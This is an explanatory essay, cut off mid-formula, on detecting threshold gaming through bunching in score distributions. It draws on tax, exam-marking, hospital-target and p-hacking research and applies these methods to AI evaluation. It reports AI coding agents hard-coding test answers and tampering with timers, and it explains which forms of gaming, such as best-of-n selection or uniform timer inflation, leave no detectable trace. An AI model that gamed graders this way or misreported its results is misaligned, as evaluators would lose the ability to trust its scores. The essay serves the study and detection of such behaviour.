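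An evaluator who only wants to count the moved runs does not need the elasticity, because the count can be estimated without knowing how strongly the agents responded to the reward. The elasticity would help predict how many more runs would cross the line if the reward for passing doubled. In economics, Moore similarly uses the amount of bunching to predict how certain changes to tax brackets would affect revenue, without estimating the elasticity.

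The evaluator still needs the counterfactual to count the outputs that moved, so part of the criticism applies to the count too. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a curve drawn across the excluded window is an extrapolation that the data inside the window can't confirm. The World Bank guide calls the assumption of a smooth, well-behaved counterfactual crucial, even for estimating the share of people who moved.

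A notch makes the count somewhat easier, provided that all the movement stays within the window. The window in the running example holds 160 runs, and would have held 160 without the cutoff. The only unknown is how they would have divided between the two bins. If the upper bin would have held d more runs than the lower one, then

runs moved = (100 − 60 − d) / 2 = 20 − d/2

We can then limit d the way Bertanha and colleagues limit the slope. If d is between −10 and 10, between 15 and 25 runs moved. If d could be as high as 40, which would mean the honest density rises steeply through the cutoff, perhaps no runs moved.

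### How much the choice of curve matters

The quadratic in the table predicts 90 runs in each excluded bin, which makes the excess mass 10 and the missing mass 30. Widening the excluded window to 1.8 to 2.2 changes the answer again for the straight line but not for the quadratic.

| Excluded window | Curve | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 2.1 | Straight line | 20 | 20 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | Quadratic | 10 | 30 |
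| 1.8 to 2.2 | Straight line | 34 | 6 |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | Quadratic | 10 | 30 |

The quadratic fits the other bins perfectly, but this is weak evidence for it, because the straight line in the first row misses by at most 8 runs and a count of 80 varies by about 9 through chance alone. The excess equals the shortfall only in the first row, but this favours the straight line only if outputs moved in one direction and stayed inside the window.

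Estimates from real data are just as sensitive to the width of the excluded window and the order of the polynomial. Blomquist and colleagues applied the polynomial method to 1960s US tax returns that Saez had also studied. As they widened the excluded window from $1,000 to $4,000 on each side of the kink, the estimated elasticity rose from 0.156 to 0.454. Song found in the same data that the standard estimate fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the order of the polynomial rose from 7 to 10.

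These figures are elasticities, but the estimated number of people who bunched can also depend on the method. At a kink, everyone above the threshold has a reason to change their income, so the analyst has to correct the bins above the window before fitting the curve. The usual correction scales those bins up in proportion and gives an excess mass of 1.29% of taxpayers. Song's correction, which moves each income back to where it would have been under the lower tax rate, gives 1.60%, about a quarter more. A pass mark needs no such correction if it doesn't affect the runs that would have passed comfortably, but it does need one if many of those runs stop early.

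*Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) recommends choosing the window in advance, then checking how the result changes at several other justifiable widths. It also warns that handling sampling error precisely does not protect against a wrong assumption about the counterfactual. If the estimated number of moved runs goes from 34 to 10 when the counterfactual curve changes, the evaluator should report that range.

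### Using an untouched comparison

There is no need to guess a curve if scores are available from a setting without the threshold. Waseem describes such a setting for companies in Pakistan, which paid the larger of a tax on profits and a small tax on turnover. For most firms the two taxes were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover, which created a kink there. In 2006, 2007 and 2009, the bunch at this point was 4.44 times the normal height of the distribution, with a standard error of 0.1. In 2008, when the turnover tax did not apply, it was 0.02 times the normal height. When the government doubled the turnover tax in 2010, the kink moved to 2.86%, and a new bunch appeared there.

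If the bunch at 1.43% had come from an ordinary feature of company accounts, it should have remained in 2008. A polynomial fitted to a single year could not have ruled out that explanation. Kleven and Waseem had similar evidence for notches, because a 2008 reform removed the notches facing wage earners, and both the bunching and the gaps disappeared.

A group that the threshold doesn't affect can also serve as a comparison. *Discretion at the Margin* applies its estimator to types of contract with no value limit, where it should find no bunching.

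For an AI grader, the equivalent would be runs of the same agents on the same task without the cutoff. Suppose 75 of 2,000 such runs score in the lower window and 85 in the upper one. The missing mass is then 75 − 60 = 15 and the excess mass is 100 − 85 = 15, so the estimate is 15 moved runs instead of 20. But the comparison counts also vary by chance, and the standard error of each mass is about 12 to 14 runs. Adding comparison runs would reduce this error, but not below the part that comes from the original 2,000 runs.

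The comparison also has to resemble the original distribution in other respects. Goff found that about two-thirds of the 27 papers already showed a comparison distribution, and proposed a way to check one. The analyst plots each percentile of one distribution against the same percentile of the other. If the points lie close to a straight line where the threshold has no effect, it is more plausible that they would also do so inside the window. The comparison could pass this check even if the agent works less carefully on every task when there is no cutoff to reach, because a uniform drop in speedup would keep the line straight. But the drop would also change how many comparison runs fall on each side of 2.0, so the evaluator would need to correct for it before counting.

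## When people bunched at thresholds, were they cheating?

We can count how many cases crossed a threshold without knowing how they got there. Economists call a change in behaviour a real response, and a change in the record alone a reporting response. If someone is trying to reach 10,000 steps, walking round the block is a real response, while shaking the phone that counts the steps is a reporting response.

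A real response can still defeat the purpose of a target. A hospital that has to move patients out of its emergency department within four hours can treat them faster, or it can send them to a ward to wait for the same treatment, and the recorded time is true in both cases.

Researchers have had to use evidence beyond the distribution, including rule changes, audits, interviews and death records, to find out what people did to produce the bunching. They have found behavior ranging from inflating exam marks to treating patients faster, which probably saved lives.

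### Exam marks in New York

The clearest case of manipulation comes from the Regents Examinations, which high-school students in New York State take to graduate. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined 1,629,910 exams taken by 514,632 New York City students between 2003 and 2010. Scores run from 0 to 100. Students needed 65 for the standard diploma and 55 for a lower one that the state was phasing out. Teachers marked the papers of students at their own school, and in mathematics and science they had to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64.

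Scores of 65 were five times as common as scores of 64 in English and 14 times as common in history (Andrews, 2016, *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam*). Dee and colleagues used a bunching estimator with a sixth-order polynomial, and set the edges of the excluded window in advance from the marking rules. They estimate that teachers lifted about 93,000 exams over a cutoff, which was 5.7% of all the exams and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The missing mass below each cutoff was always close to the excess mass above it.

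Students could hardly have caused the bunching by working harder. Only the graders had the chart that converts an exam's points into its final score, so a student couldn't tell which answer would bring the score to 65. Dee and colleagues also counted only each student's first attempt, because students who retake an exam until they pass would bunch above the pass mark even if graders changed nothing.

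Honest corrections in the second marking could have moved more papers up across the cutoff than down, because a paper that deserved 66 but got 63 by mistake would be marked again, while one that deserved 63 but got 66 would not. But honest corrections would also have lowered some scores to below the re-marking range and raised others well past the cutoff. Dee and colleagues found no surplus of scores below that range. In mathematics and science, almost all the surplus above it lay exactly on 55 and 65. In English, where one more essay point typically adds four points to the final score, the surplus extended a few points past the cutoff.

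In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. In May the state banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and in October it ruled that teachers would have to stop marking their own students' exams. New York City piloted central marking at about half of its high schools in June 2012 and extended it to all of them a year later. The table gives the estimated share of near-miss exams that markers raised to the 65 cutoff.

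| Exam date | Marking rules | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Local marking, with re-marking | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| June 2011 | Local marking, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| June 2012 | Central marking in the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| June 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

(The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average because they cover only the 65 cutoff, which by then was the one that mattered for nearly all students.)

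The ban on re-marking ended honest corrections as well as dishonest ones, so the 2011 fall doesn't show which kind had caused the bunching. The 2012 comparison is better evidence. Both groups of schools had the same pass mark and diploma at stake, and the bunching vanished only where teachers no longer marked their own school's papers. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central marking would have been enough without the earlier ban. They also checked the state's tests for younger children, which had high stakes but were marked centrally, and found no jump at the cutoff.

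The teachers seem to have had little to gain. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted 44.1% of near misses, compared with 43.8% at schools that had met them. In a randomised trial, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, including higher Regents pass rates. Those schools lifted 41.3%, slightly less than the 44.2% at schools without the bonus. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

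Lifting a student's score raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. After the reforms, more students with marginal scores failed and retook the exam. The share who scored 75 or more within two years rose by 3.8 points, which suggests that the extra marks had allowed some students to skip material they could have learned.

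In this case the graders caused the bunching, not the people they were grading. A judge model that rounds up near misses could cause the same bunching in the scores of AI outputs, even if the model under test had done nothing to exploit the judge.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

England's waiting-time target for emergency departments shows that bunching at a threshold can reflect a lot of real effort. Since 2004, hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, 98% at first and 95% from late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

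Patients' departures soon bunched just before the four-hour limit. Locker (2006), in *Are these emergency department performance data real?*, reported the peak and set out to investigate whether hospitals were manipulating their figures. *Performing or not performing*, a later analysis of public data, compares two hospitals with similar patients in 2014–15. Almost the same share of patients stayed past the limit at each (4.7% and 4.5%), but 20.8% left in the last 20 minutes before it at one hospital, against 8.6% at the other. Nationally, the peak was much sharper among patients admitted to a ward than among those sent home.

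Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied what happened to the patients in the peak. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and data on later hospital treatment and deaths. To estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, they drew a polynomial curve across the range from three hours to six hours and 40 minutes. They found that the target shortened waits in this range by 21 minutes on average. Patients who would have waited more than four hours but left within four hours saved an average of 59 minutes.

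Some of this could have been false recording. If staff record times honestly, the last digit of the minutes should be spread evenly from 0 to 9. The departures from an even spread suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. This check would miss false times whose last digits were evenly spread, but Gruber and colleagues have other evidence. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If hospitals were producing the peak by altering recorded times, these hospitals could have altered a few more records and avoided fines and bad publicity.

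Another part of the peak came from admissions that did little for the patient. The target raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, yet patients did not have significantly more procedures or significantly longer hospital stays. Gruber and colleagues infer that many of the extra admissions were placeholders used to meet the target. The government paid hospitals for them, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. These admissions resemble reward hacking because they met the measured target without providing the care it was supposed to speed up.

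But the target also appears to have saved lives. Among the patients it affected, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%.

Reaching that figure took more than comparing death rates on either side of four hours, because patients with long waits tend to be sicker. When a hospital moves some of them to just under four hours, the death rate there should rise even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the change of patients alone:

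expected rate = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × b

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left in that hour anyway, a is their death rate without the target, and b is the death rate without the target for the patients who moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 70%, a is 2% and b is 4%. The expected rate is then 2.6%. If the observed rate is 2.2%, the target has lowered the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

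The value of b depends on the strong assumption that doctors did not pick out especially healthy or sick patients to hurry through. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption on characteristics that a target can't change. The average age and the share of patients arriving by ambulance matched the predictions, but sex and previous illness differed slightly from them. The patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories than the assumption implies. If they were also sicker in ways that weren't recorded, the target prevented more deaths than estimated.

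Shorter waits explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, deaths fell most where waits fell most, which was among the more severe conditions. Admissions rose no more for those conditions than for others. On days when wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions to meet the target, but the effect on deaths was about the same. A separate study of more than 5 million English patients, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED*, found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived.

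The main weakness is that Gruber and colleagues had no data from before the target and no hospitals without it. Hospitals can't easily fake a death record, but the researchers still had to estimate the death rate without the target by extrapolating across the excluded window. The method also assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. When many people were close to the limit, new arrivals with predicted stays over three hours waited longer, as staff attended to the urgent cases. There was no similar effect on those with shorter predicted stays, which supports the assumption.

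The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. An analyst who treated every case in the peak as cheating would have missed this benefit.

### Similar targets elsewhere

New Zealand introduced a six-hour target in 2009. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals using length-of-stay data from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with staff. They measured the size of each peak among admitted patients as

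spike = a − (b + c) / 2

where a is the percentage of patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit, and b and c are the percentages in the 15 minutes before and after that. If a is 9%, b is 4% and c is 2%, the spike is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of about 4 points and the other had one of more than 8.

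The last digits of the recorded times suggested that some were false. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have exactly 360, the longest stay that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. In the three hospitals without an earlier target of their own, the excess of 360s appeared only after the national target began, so a general habit of rounding can't easily explain it.

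The interviewer hadn't asked about gaming, but staff brought it up. Johnston reported one such admission in *Emergency department staffer admits 'falsifying' health target data under management pressure*. Hospitals also moved patients close to the limit into short-stay units, where the clock no longer ran. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that gaming grew after the hospitals had made their real improvements. The meaning of a bunch can therefore change over time, even at the same hospital under the same target.

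One form of gaming improved a hospital's score without adding to the peak at the six-hour limit. The hospital took patients referred by family doctors, transferred them straight to a short-stay unit, and recorded them as emergency visits of 15 minutes or less. Tenbensel and colleagues accept that the transfers could be good clinical practice, but count them as gaming because emergency staff had not cared for these patients.

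In Canberra, an audit found false records directly. According to iTnews' *Canberra Hospital embroiled in data scandal*, forensic accountants found that staff had altered 11,700 emergency department records, about 6% of those stored. An executive admitted to changing some of them, telling investigators it was "the only thing that worked" to reach the benchmarks. A speaker in the territory's parliament quoted the Auditor-General as dating the manipulation to between 2009 and early 2012 (ACT Hansard, 2013). The ACT Government finished correcting the waiting times and lengths of stay in August 2012. An analyst with both the altered and the corrected records could measure how much bunching the false entries had caused, and so test bunching-based detection against known cheating.

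Good care and unreliable data can also occur together. *Measuring emergency department patient wait time* (Queensland Audit Office, 2021) repeats the findings of Queensland's 2014–15 audit of a four-hour target. The audit found that efforts to meet the target had not compromised patient safety or the quality of care, but that checks on the data were weak or absent. Knowing that patients were safe would not have been enough to conclude that the recorded times were true.

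### Results that just reach significance

It is harder to find out why published research results bunch at the 5% significance threshold. Brodeur and co-authors, among others, have looked for p-hacking in the distribution of test statistics in economics. But journal editors are often reluctant to publish results that are not significant, and this can also leave a surplus on the significant side, even if no researcher has moved a result. Elliott and colleagues found evidence of p-hacking in data where older tests had found none, but they note that where journals select results this way, their tests detect p-hacking and publication bias jointly.

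Company experiments largely avoid this problem because the platform that runs them also stores the failures. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and compares the results. The experimenter can watch the p-value change as data arrive and stop the test as soon as it drops below 0.05. This produces more false discoveries than the 5% threshold is meant to allow, because the p-value has many opportunities to dip below it by chance.

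*A meta-analytic investigation of 𝑝-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* looked for p-hacking in 2,482 tests run by 245 companies between 2014 and 2017. The platform seemed likely to encourage it, because the dashboard moved a result from a "pending" list to an "actionable" one and changed its colour when it passed the 5% threshold. Yet the final p-values showed little or no sign of a jump at 0.05. In simulations with the same number of tests, the method was very likely to detect even a modest amount of p-hacking, so the absence of a clear jump is evidence against p-hacking in these tests.

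The histogram alone could have given the wrong answer. With bins 0.04 wide, many more p-values seemed to fall just below 0.05 than just above it, but with bins 0.02 wide the difference disappeared.

The same paper cites an opposite result from Berman and colleagues, who studied more than 2,000 experiments on a commercial platform in 2018. They concluded that over 70% of experimenters stopped their tests when the p-value fell below 0.10. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the thresholds and settings differed. Together they show that people don't always bunch at a cutoff, even when they can see it and are free to stop.

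Even a clear jump at the significance threshold in A/B tests would not prove dishonesty. Some users mistakenly believe that the purpose of a test is to reach significance, and a dashboard that marks a result as actionable may reinforce that belief. An employee who wants credit for a successful experiment might stop the test at the same moment as a user who is honestly mistaken. A log of the p-value over time would show when each of them stopped, but not why. In practice, the company needs to know whether the winning page is better, which it could check by rerunning the test with a fixed number of visitors.

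### Taxes and the choice of rule change

Bunching on tax returns is also hard to interpret. Saez found bunching at a tax-credit threshold only among the self-employed. They may have misreported their income, since they report it themselves, while employers report wages to the tax authority. But self-employed people also have more freedom to choose their hours, so they may have actually earned the amounts they reported. An audit could separate the two explanations by establishing the true incomes of the people at the threshold, which would be spread out if they had misreported and bunched at the threshold if they had adjusted their work.

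A rule change doesn't always show whether people who bunched were cheating. Pakistan's 2008 reform gave strong evidence that tax notches had caused the bunching among wage earners. But it removed both the reason to earn less and the reason to declare less, so it couldn't show which of the two they had been doing. Central marking in New York was more informative because it left the pass mark and its consequences in place and removed only the teachers' chance to adjust their own students' scores.

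Evaluators of AI agents face a similar choice. They could remove the 2.0 cutoff from the code-optimisation task, which would show whether the cutoff caused the bunching. Or they could keep the cutoff but move the timer out of the agents' reach, which would show how much of the bunching depended on tampering with the timer.

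## Which kinds of reward hacking leave a jump at the threshold, and which leave none?

Reward hacking produces a surplus of scores just past the cutoff only if the model was given the cutoff in its instructions or learned it in training. The model must also be able to raise its score in small steps, and gain so little from going further that it stops soon after passing. For example, a model that tampers with a timer could make its program look 2.03 times as fast or 500 times as fast. Both results pass a cutoff of 2.0, but only 2.03 adds to the surplus just past it.

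### Do models respond to a cutoff?

A model that is told the cutoff may not act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave language models short factual questions under a scoring rule with a threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned t. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above t, and decline more often as t rises.

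Moon tested three training stages of each of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of questions the models declined by only 0.8 percentage points. Without that offer, the same increase lowered the share by 5.5 points. The offer had a far larger effect than the threshold, raising the share from 20% to 91% when t was 0.75.

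The models might have failed because they couldn't judge their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon ran a second test that told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. The somewhat larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to decide about their own answers, raising the threshold changed how often they abstained by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

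The strongest models respond more to the threshold. In a case study by Kalai et al. that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as t rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than if they had never answered. An agent optimising code also has an easier task, because it can read a speedup of 1.96 from a test and compare it with 2.0. Moon's results are a reason to check whether a model responds to a cutoff, but they don't show that coding agents would ignore one.

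A model trained to respond to some thresholds may not respond correctly to a new one. Moon trained one of the models to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking for a short reply raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. If agents behave like this, whether their scores bunch could depend on the prompt.

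Models can also learn a cutoff that the prompt never mentions. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) told models about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and asked what this implied for future patients. When the p-value was 0.049, GPT-4o chose "more likely to recover" on drug A in all 100 attempts. When it was 0.051, GPT-4o did so in 31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 Mini went from 100 to zero. Adding a professional warning against relying on such thresholds sharpened GPT-4o's split to 99 at 0.049 and 10 at 0.051.

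Whether the models' answers split at p = 0.05 depended on the question. When McShane and colleagues asked which drug doctors should prescribe, GPT-4o chose drug A 100 times when the p-value was 0.049 and 99 times when it was 0.051. The models are older, and they were interpreting results rather than producing them. The experiment shows that a model can absorb a conventional cutoff from its training, but not that it would adjust an analysis to get past one.

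### Step size and stopping

The more each invalid step adds to a score, the less closely scores can gather just past a cutoff. In the sales-quota test described earlier, each invalid sale adds its full value to the total. A model that stops as soon as it reaches the quota could overshoot by almost the value of one sale, so large sales would spread the totals over a wide range above the quota.

It is also unclear whether agents stop once they pass the threshold. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examines when agents stop working on two sets of long tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, the agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, typically after using about a third of their budget. Agents were more likely to stop if they had recently submitted work, but a recent improvement in score did not predict stopping. The last submission was the best so far only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on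 FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

An agent's final scores could bunch just past the cutoff if it submits its work because it has reached the cutoff, but they could fall anywhere if it submits whenever it finishes a piece of the task.

### Four ways to game the same grader

The table shows four kinds of gaming in the code-optimisation task. The numbers are invented, based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.02 across repeated timings of one program.

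| Behaviour | What the agent does | Where the score lands | Surplus just past 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold search | Times a program again and again until it passes | Mostly 2.00 to 2.04 | Yes |
| Best-of-n selection | Times every program ten times and submits the highest result | About 0.03 above the true speedup | No |
| Hard-coding visible tests | Stores the answers to the inputs it can see | Often in the hundreds | No |
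| Tampering with the grader | Changes the timer | Wherever the altered timer puts it | Only if the agent aims close to 2.0 |

Suppose a program's true speedup is 1.98 and the threshold is 2.0. Each timing has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, so an agent that times the program ten times without changing it has an 82% chance of passing at least once. The passing results average 2.01, and about 99% of them are below 2.04.

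Best-of-n selection also benefits from lucky timings, but it raises scores whether or not they are near the cutoff. The highest score from ten timings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.03, whether the program's true score is 1.5, 1.98 or 3.0. If the density of scores is flat near the cutoff of 2.0, about as many runs leave the window just above it as enter, so the histogram there barely changes.

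*SpecBench* (2026) includes a maximising search of this kind. Its agents edit code for 100 steps, using a public score to choose between candidates. The researchers also check a private score, and they label a result reward hacking if the public score improves and the private one does not. The search has no cutoff to stop at, so there is no reason to expect a jump.

#### Hard-coding

A program that looks up stored answers runs almost instantly. If the original takes 10 seconds and the lookup takes 0.02 seconds, the speedup is 500x. If the score is the share of tests passed, a program that hard-codes every visible answer scores 100%.

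Real attempts at hard-coding are less thorough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that the agents could open or edit. The study held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

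On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude hard-coded answers three times, Codex once and Gemini never. Two of Claude's three attempts failed even the visible tests, because Claude had hard-coded only some of the cases. Claude's third attempt and Codex's only one passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Hard-coding was much more common on nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions; Codex did it four times, Claude three times and Gemini twice.

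Claude also submitted about 30 heuristic solutions to the unambiguous problems, such as code that solved small inputs properly and returned a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behaviour, but not as clear reward hacking. About 24 failed the visible tests, three passed only the visible tests, and three passed both the visible and held-out tests.

A histogram of scores would have helped little here. A solution had to pass every visible test, so the cutoff was also the maximum score, and honest solutions scored the same as successful hacks. The test script also stopped at the first failure, so it didn't measure how close failed attempts came to passing. Even if the pass mark had been 80% of the tests, an agent copying answers from a file would have had little reason to stop there, because the remaining answers were just as easy to copy.

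#### Tampering

An agent that controls the timer can choose almost any score, but the known cases tend to overshoot the threshold. The o3 program described earlier appeared to run almost infinitely fast, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which tests code for graphics chips, describes agents that bypassed the timer to get artificially low running times.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports results from training a model to speed up such code. The timer covered only the chip's main work queue, so the model learned to put work on other queues. Of 250 programs, 82 used this loophole, and the apparent overall speedup was 18. The final system, trained with measures against such hacks, averaged 3.12. An average doesn't show where each program scored, but 18 is far too high for most of the gain to have come from programs just past 2.0.

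Checks for extreme scores could change this. During training, *CUDA-L1* re-measured any speedup above 3 on a second chip. A model that learned of such a rule would have a reason to keep its tampered scores below 3, which in the running example would bring them closer to the cutoff.

Tampering and hard-coding can leave a jump at the threshold even when their scores land far from it, if agents hack only after failing. Suppose we expect 80 honest runs in each of the windows just below and just above the threshold of 2.0, and a quarter of the runs that would have failed switch to a hack that scores 500. The lower window would fall to 60 runs while the upper one stayed at 80, so the density would jump at 2.0 with no surplus just above it. If agents hacked from the start, without knowing whether honest work would pass, they would remove runs equally from both windows and leave no jump.

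### Why threshold search always leaves a jump

Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, worked out which kinds of selection leave any trace in a distribution of t-statistics, close relatives of the z-statistics described earlier. In this model, an honest result is

T = H + Z

where H is the true effect in units of the standard error, and Z is random error that follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. H can vary from study to study in any way. The distribution of honest results is therefore a blend of normal curves centred on different effects. Each of those curves is smooth, so the blend is smooth too.

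Faridani calls selection undetectable if it changes the distribution into one that a different set of true effects could have produced without selection. No valid test that uses only the distribution can detect it.

In Faridani's example of threshold search, a researcher reports the first result if it passes the cutoff. Otherwise, the researcher obtains a second result and reports the larger of the two. The size of the jump is easy to calculate if the two results are independent draws from one distribution. Let f be the density of a single result at the cutoff and F the probability that it falls short. A reported score just above the cutoff is either a first result, or a second result after a failure. A score just below requires both results to fall short, and either one could be the larger. The densities are

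just above: f + F × f = f(1 + F)

just below: 2 × F × f

jump: f(1 − F)

The jump is positive unless passing is impossible. Since an honest distribution has no jumps, threshold search is always detectable with enough data.

However, counts can jump at the threshold without bunching just above it. Suppose each agent in the running example makes two unrelated attempts, each with a 50% chance of passing, and the honest count is 80 per window. The window just above 2.0 would then hold about 120 runs and the one below about 77. But the windows further up would also hold 50% more runs than a single attempt would give, because a fresh attempt that passes can land anywhere above the cutoff. The counts would therefore form a step at 2.0, which a bunching estimator that looks for a local surplus would misread. A bunch just past the line requires small changes in score, such as those from re-timing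 a program or tuning it slightly.

A test can miss a jump even when one must exist. Faridani repeatedly drew samples of 1,500 real medical trials and simulated threshold search in every trial. If a trial's main outcome was not significant, Faridani replaced it with one other outcome whenever that one was more significant. A density-discontinuity test detected this in only 1% to 4% of the samples, depending on how Faridani handled rounding, which is no higher than the test's false-alarm rate in the same simulations.

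### When best-of-n selection looks honest

Now suppose that the researcher always obtains two results and reports the larger. If the true effects follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reported result is

Z₁ (true effect) + max(Z₂, Z₃) (the luckier of two errors)

where the three Zs are independent draws from that same normal curve. But an honest researcher could produce exactly the same distribution:

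max(Z₂, Z₃) (true effect) + Z₁ (ordinary error)

The sum is the same in both versions, and only the labels differ. The true effects average 0.56 in the honest version and zero in the selected version, but an analyst could not tell the two apart even with unlimited data.

This doesn't depend on choosing exactly those numbers. Faridani considers a researcher who reports the largest of k results that share a true effect. The errors in any two of them have correlation ρ. The true effects include an independent, normally distributed part with variance s², plus anything else. The selection is undetectable if

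s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

With two independent results, s² must be at least 0.5, and with eight it must be at least 0.875. A value of 1 is enough for any number of results. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half as much spread is enough.

The condition comes from writing the largest of the k results as their average plus its distance above that average. When the errors are normal, these two parts are independent, and the error in the average is normal with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. If this variance and s² add up to at least 1, there is enough normal variation to account for all the error in an honest result, and whatever is left over can be mistaken for true effects.

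Faridani compares three cases in which a researcher gets eight tries. In the first, every true effect is zero, and the researcher reports the first significant result, or the last result if none is significant. If significance means a t-statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction, the density of reported t-statistics is almost ten times higher just past the threshold than just short of it.

In the second case, the true effects are again zero, but the researcher reports the largest of the eight results. The curve has no jump, but the selection is still detectable because the reported results have a variance of only 0.37, and random error alone would give honest results a variance of at least 1. In the third case, the researcher again reports the largest result, but the true effects vary around 0.5 with a variance of 1. This variance exceeds 0.875, so the selection can't be detected.

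Program timings would usually resemble the third case. Suppose that true speedups vary normally between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that timer noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.02. In units of the noise, s is 25 and s² is 625, although a value of 1 would be enough. Picking the fastest of any number of timings would therefore leave no trace in the histogram.

Other ways of exaggerating results are undetectable whatever the true effects are. If researchers calculate two standard errors, one correct and one half that size, and always report the smaller, they will find significance in about 33% of studies where the true effect is zero, instead of 5%. Yet a two-sided analysis can't distinguish their results from those of honest studies of varied effects. A tampered timer that halves every recorded time would act similarly, because doubling every speedup stretches the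 distribution without creating a jump.

In another of Faridani's examples, a journal publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that its true effect is positive. If the true effects follow a normal curve around zero, the published results look exactly as they would if every effect were positive, even though a third of them come from negative effects.

### The projection test

A density-discontinuity test can miss selection that is detectable but leaves no jump, such as the second eight-try case. Faridani's projection test instead asks whether any set of true effects could explain the whole distribution. It has four steps:

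1. Build a large set of possible honest distributions by blending normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, in any proportions.
2. Find the blend closest to the observed distribution. Faridani recommends giving the most weight to differences near the significance threshold.
3. Measure the remaining distance between the two.
4. Resample the data to estimate how large a distance chance could produce, and reject honest reporting if the observed distance is larger.

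With enough data, this test will detect every form of selection detectable from the distribution, though small amounts are much harder to detect. In the medical-trial simulations, it detected the threshold search about 99% of the time. When every trial reported its most significant outcome, it detected the selection in 71% to 78% of samples, while the density-discontinuity test detected it in at most 5%.

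Faridani also ran the projection test on published research. Among 19,155 t-statistics from economics articles, it found distortions in all four research designs examined. It found none among 17,680 results from large medical trials, so it does not reject every large dataset.

The test requires that the shape and size of the random error be known in advance. This is reasonable for t-statistics, because dividing an estimate by its standard error makes the error's standard deviation about 1, and in large samples the error is close to normal. Faridani can allow for small departures from this assumed error, and reports how large a departure would have to be to produce a rejection on its own.

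Few scores for AI outputs have a known error distribution. Timing noise varies with the program and the machine, and the share of 20 unit tests passed can take only 21 values. An evaluator could estimate timing noise by running the same programs many times. But if the noise is small, almost any score distribution that lacks very sharp features could arise without reward hacking, and the projection test would detect little beyond the jumps that simpler tests already detect. The projection test is better suited to AI agents that analyse data and report t-statistics, where the assumption of a known error distribution holds as well as it does for human researchers.

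### How noise moves the bunch

Threshold search leaves a clean jump only if the evaluator records the same score that made the agent stop. Many benchmarks time the final program again in a separate run. An agent that stops at exactly the 2.00 threshold would then fail that run about half the time, so it should aim higher.

If the noise in the final timing is normal with standard deviation σ, a program with a true speedup of

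2.0 + 2σ

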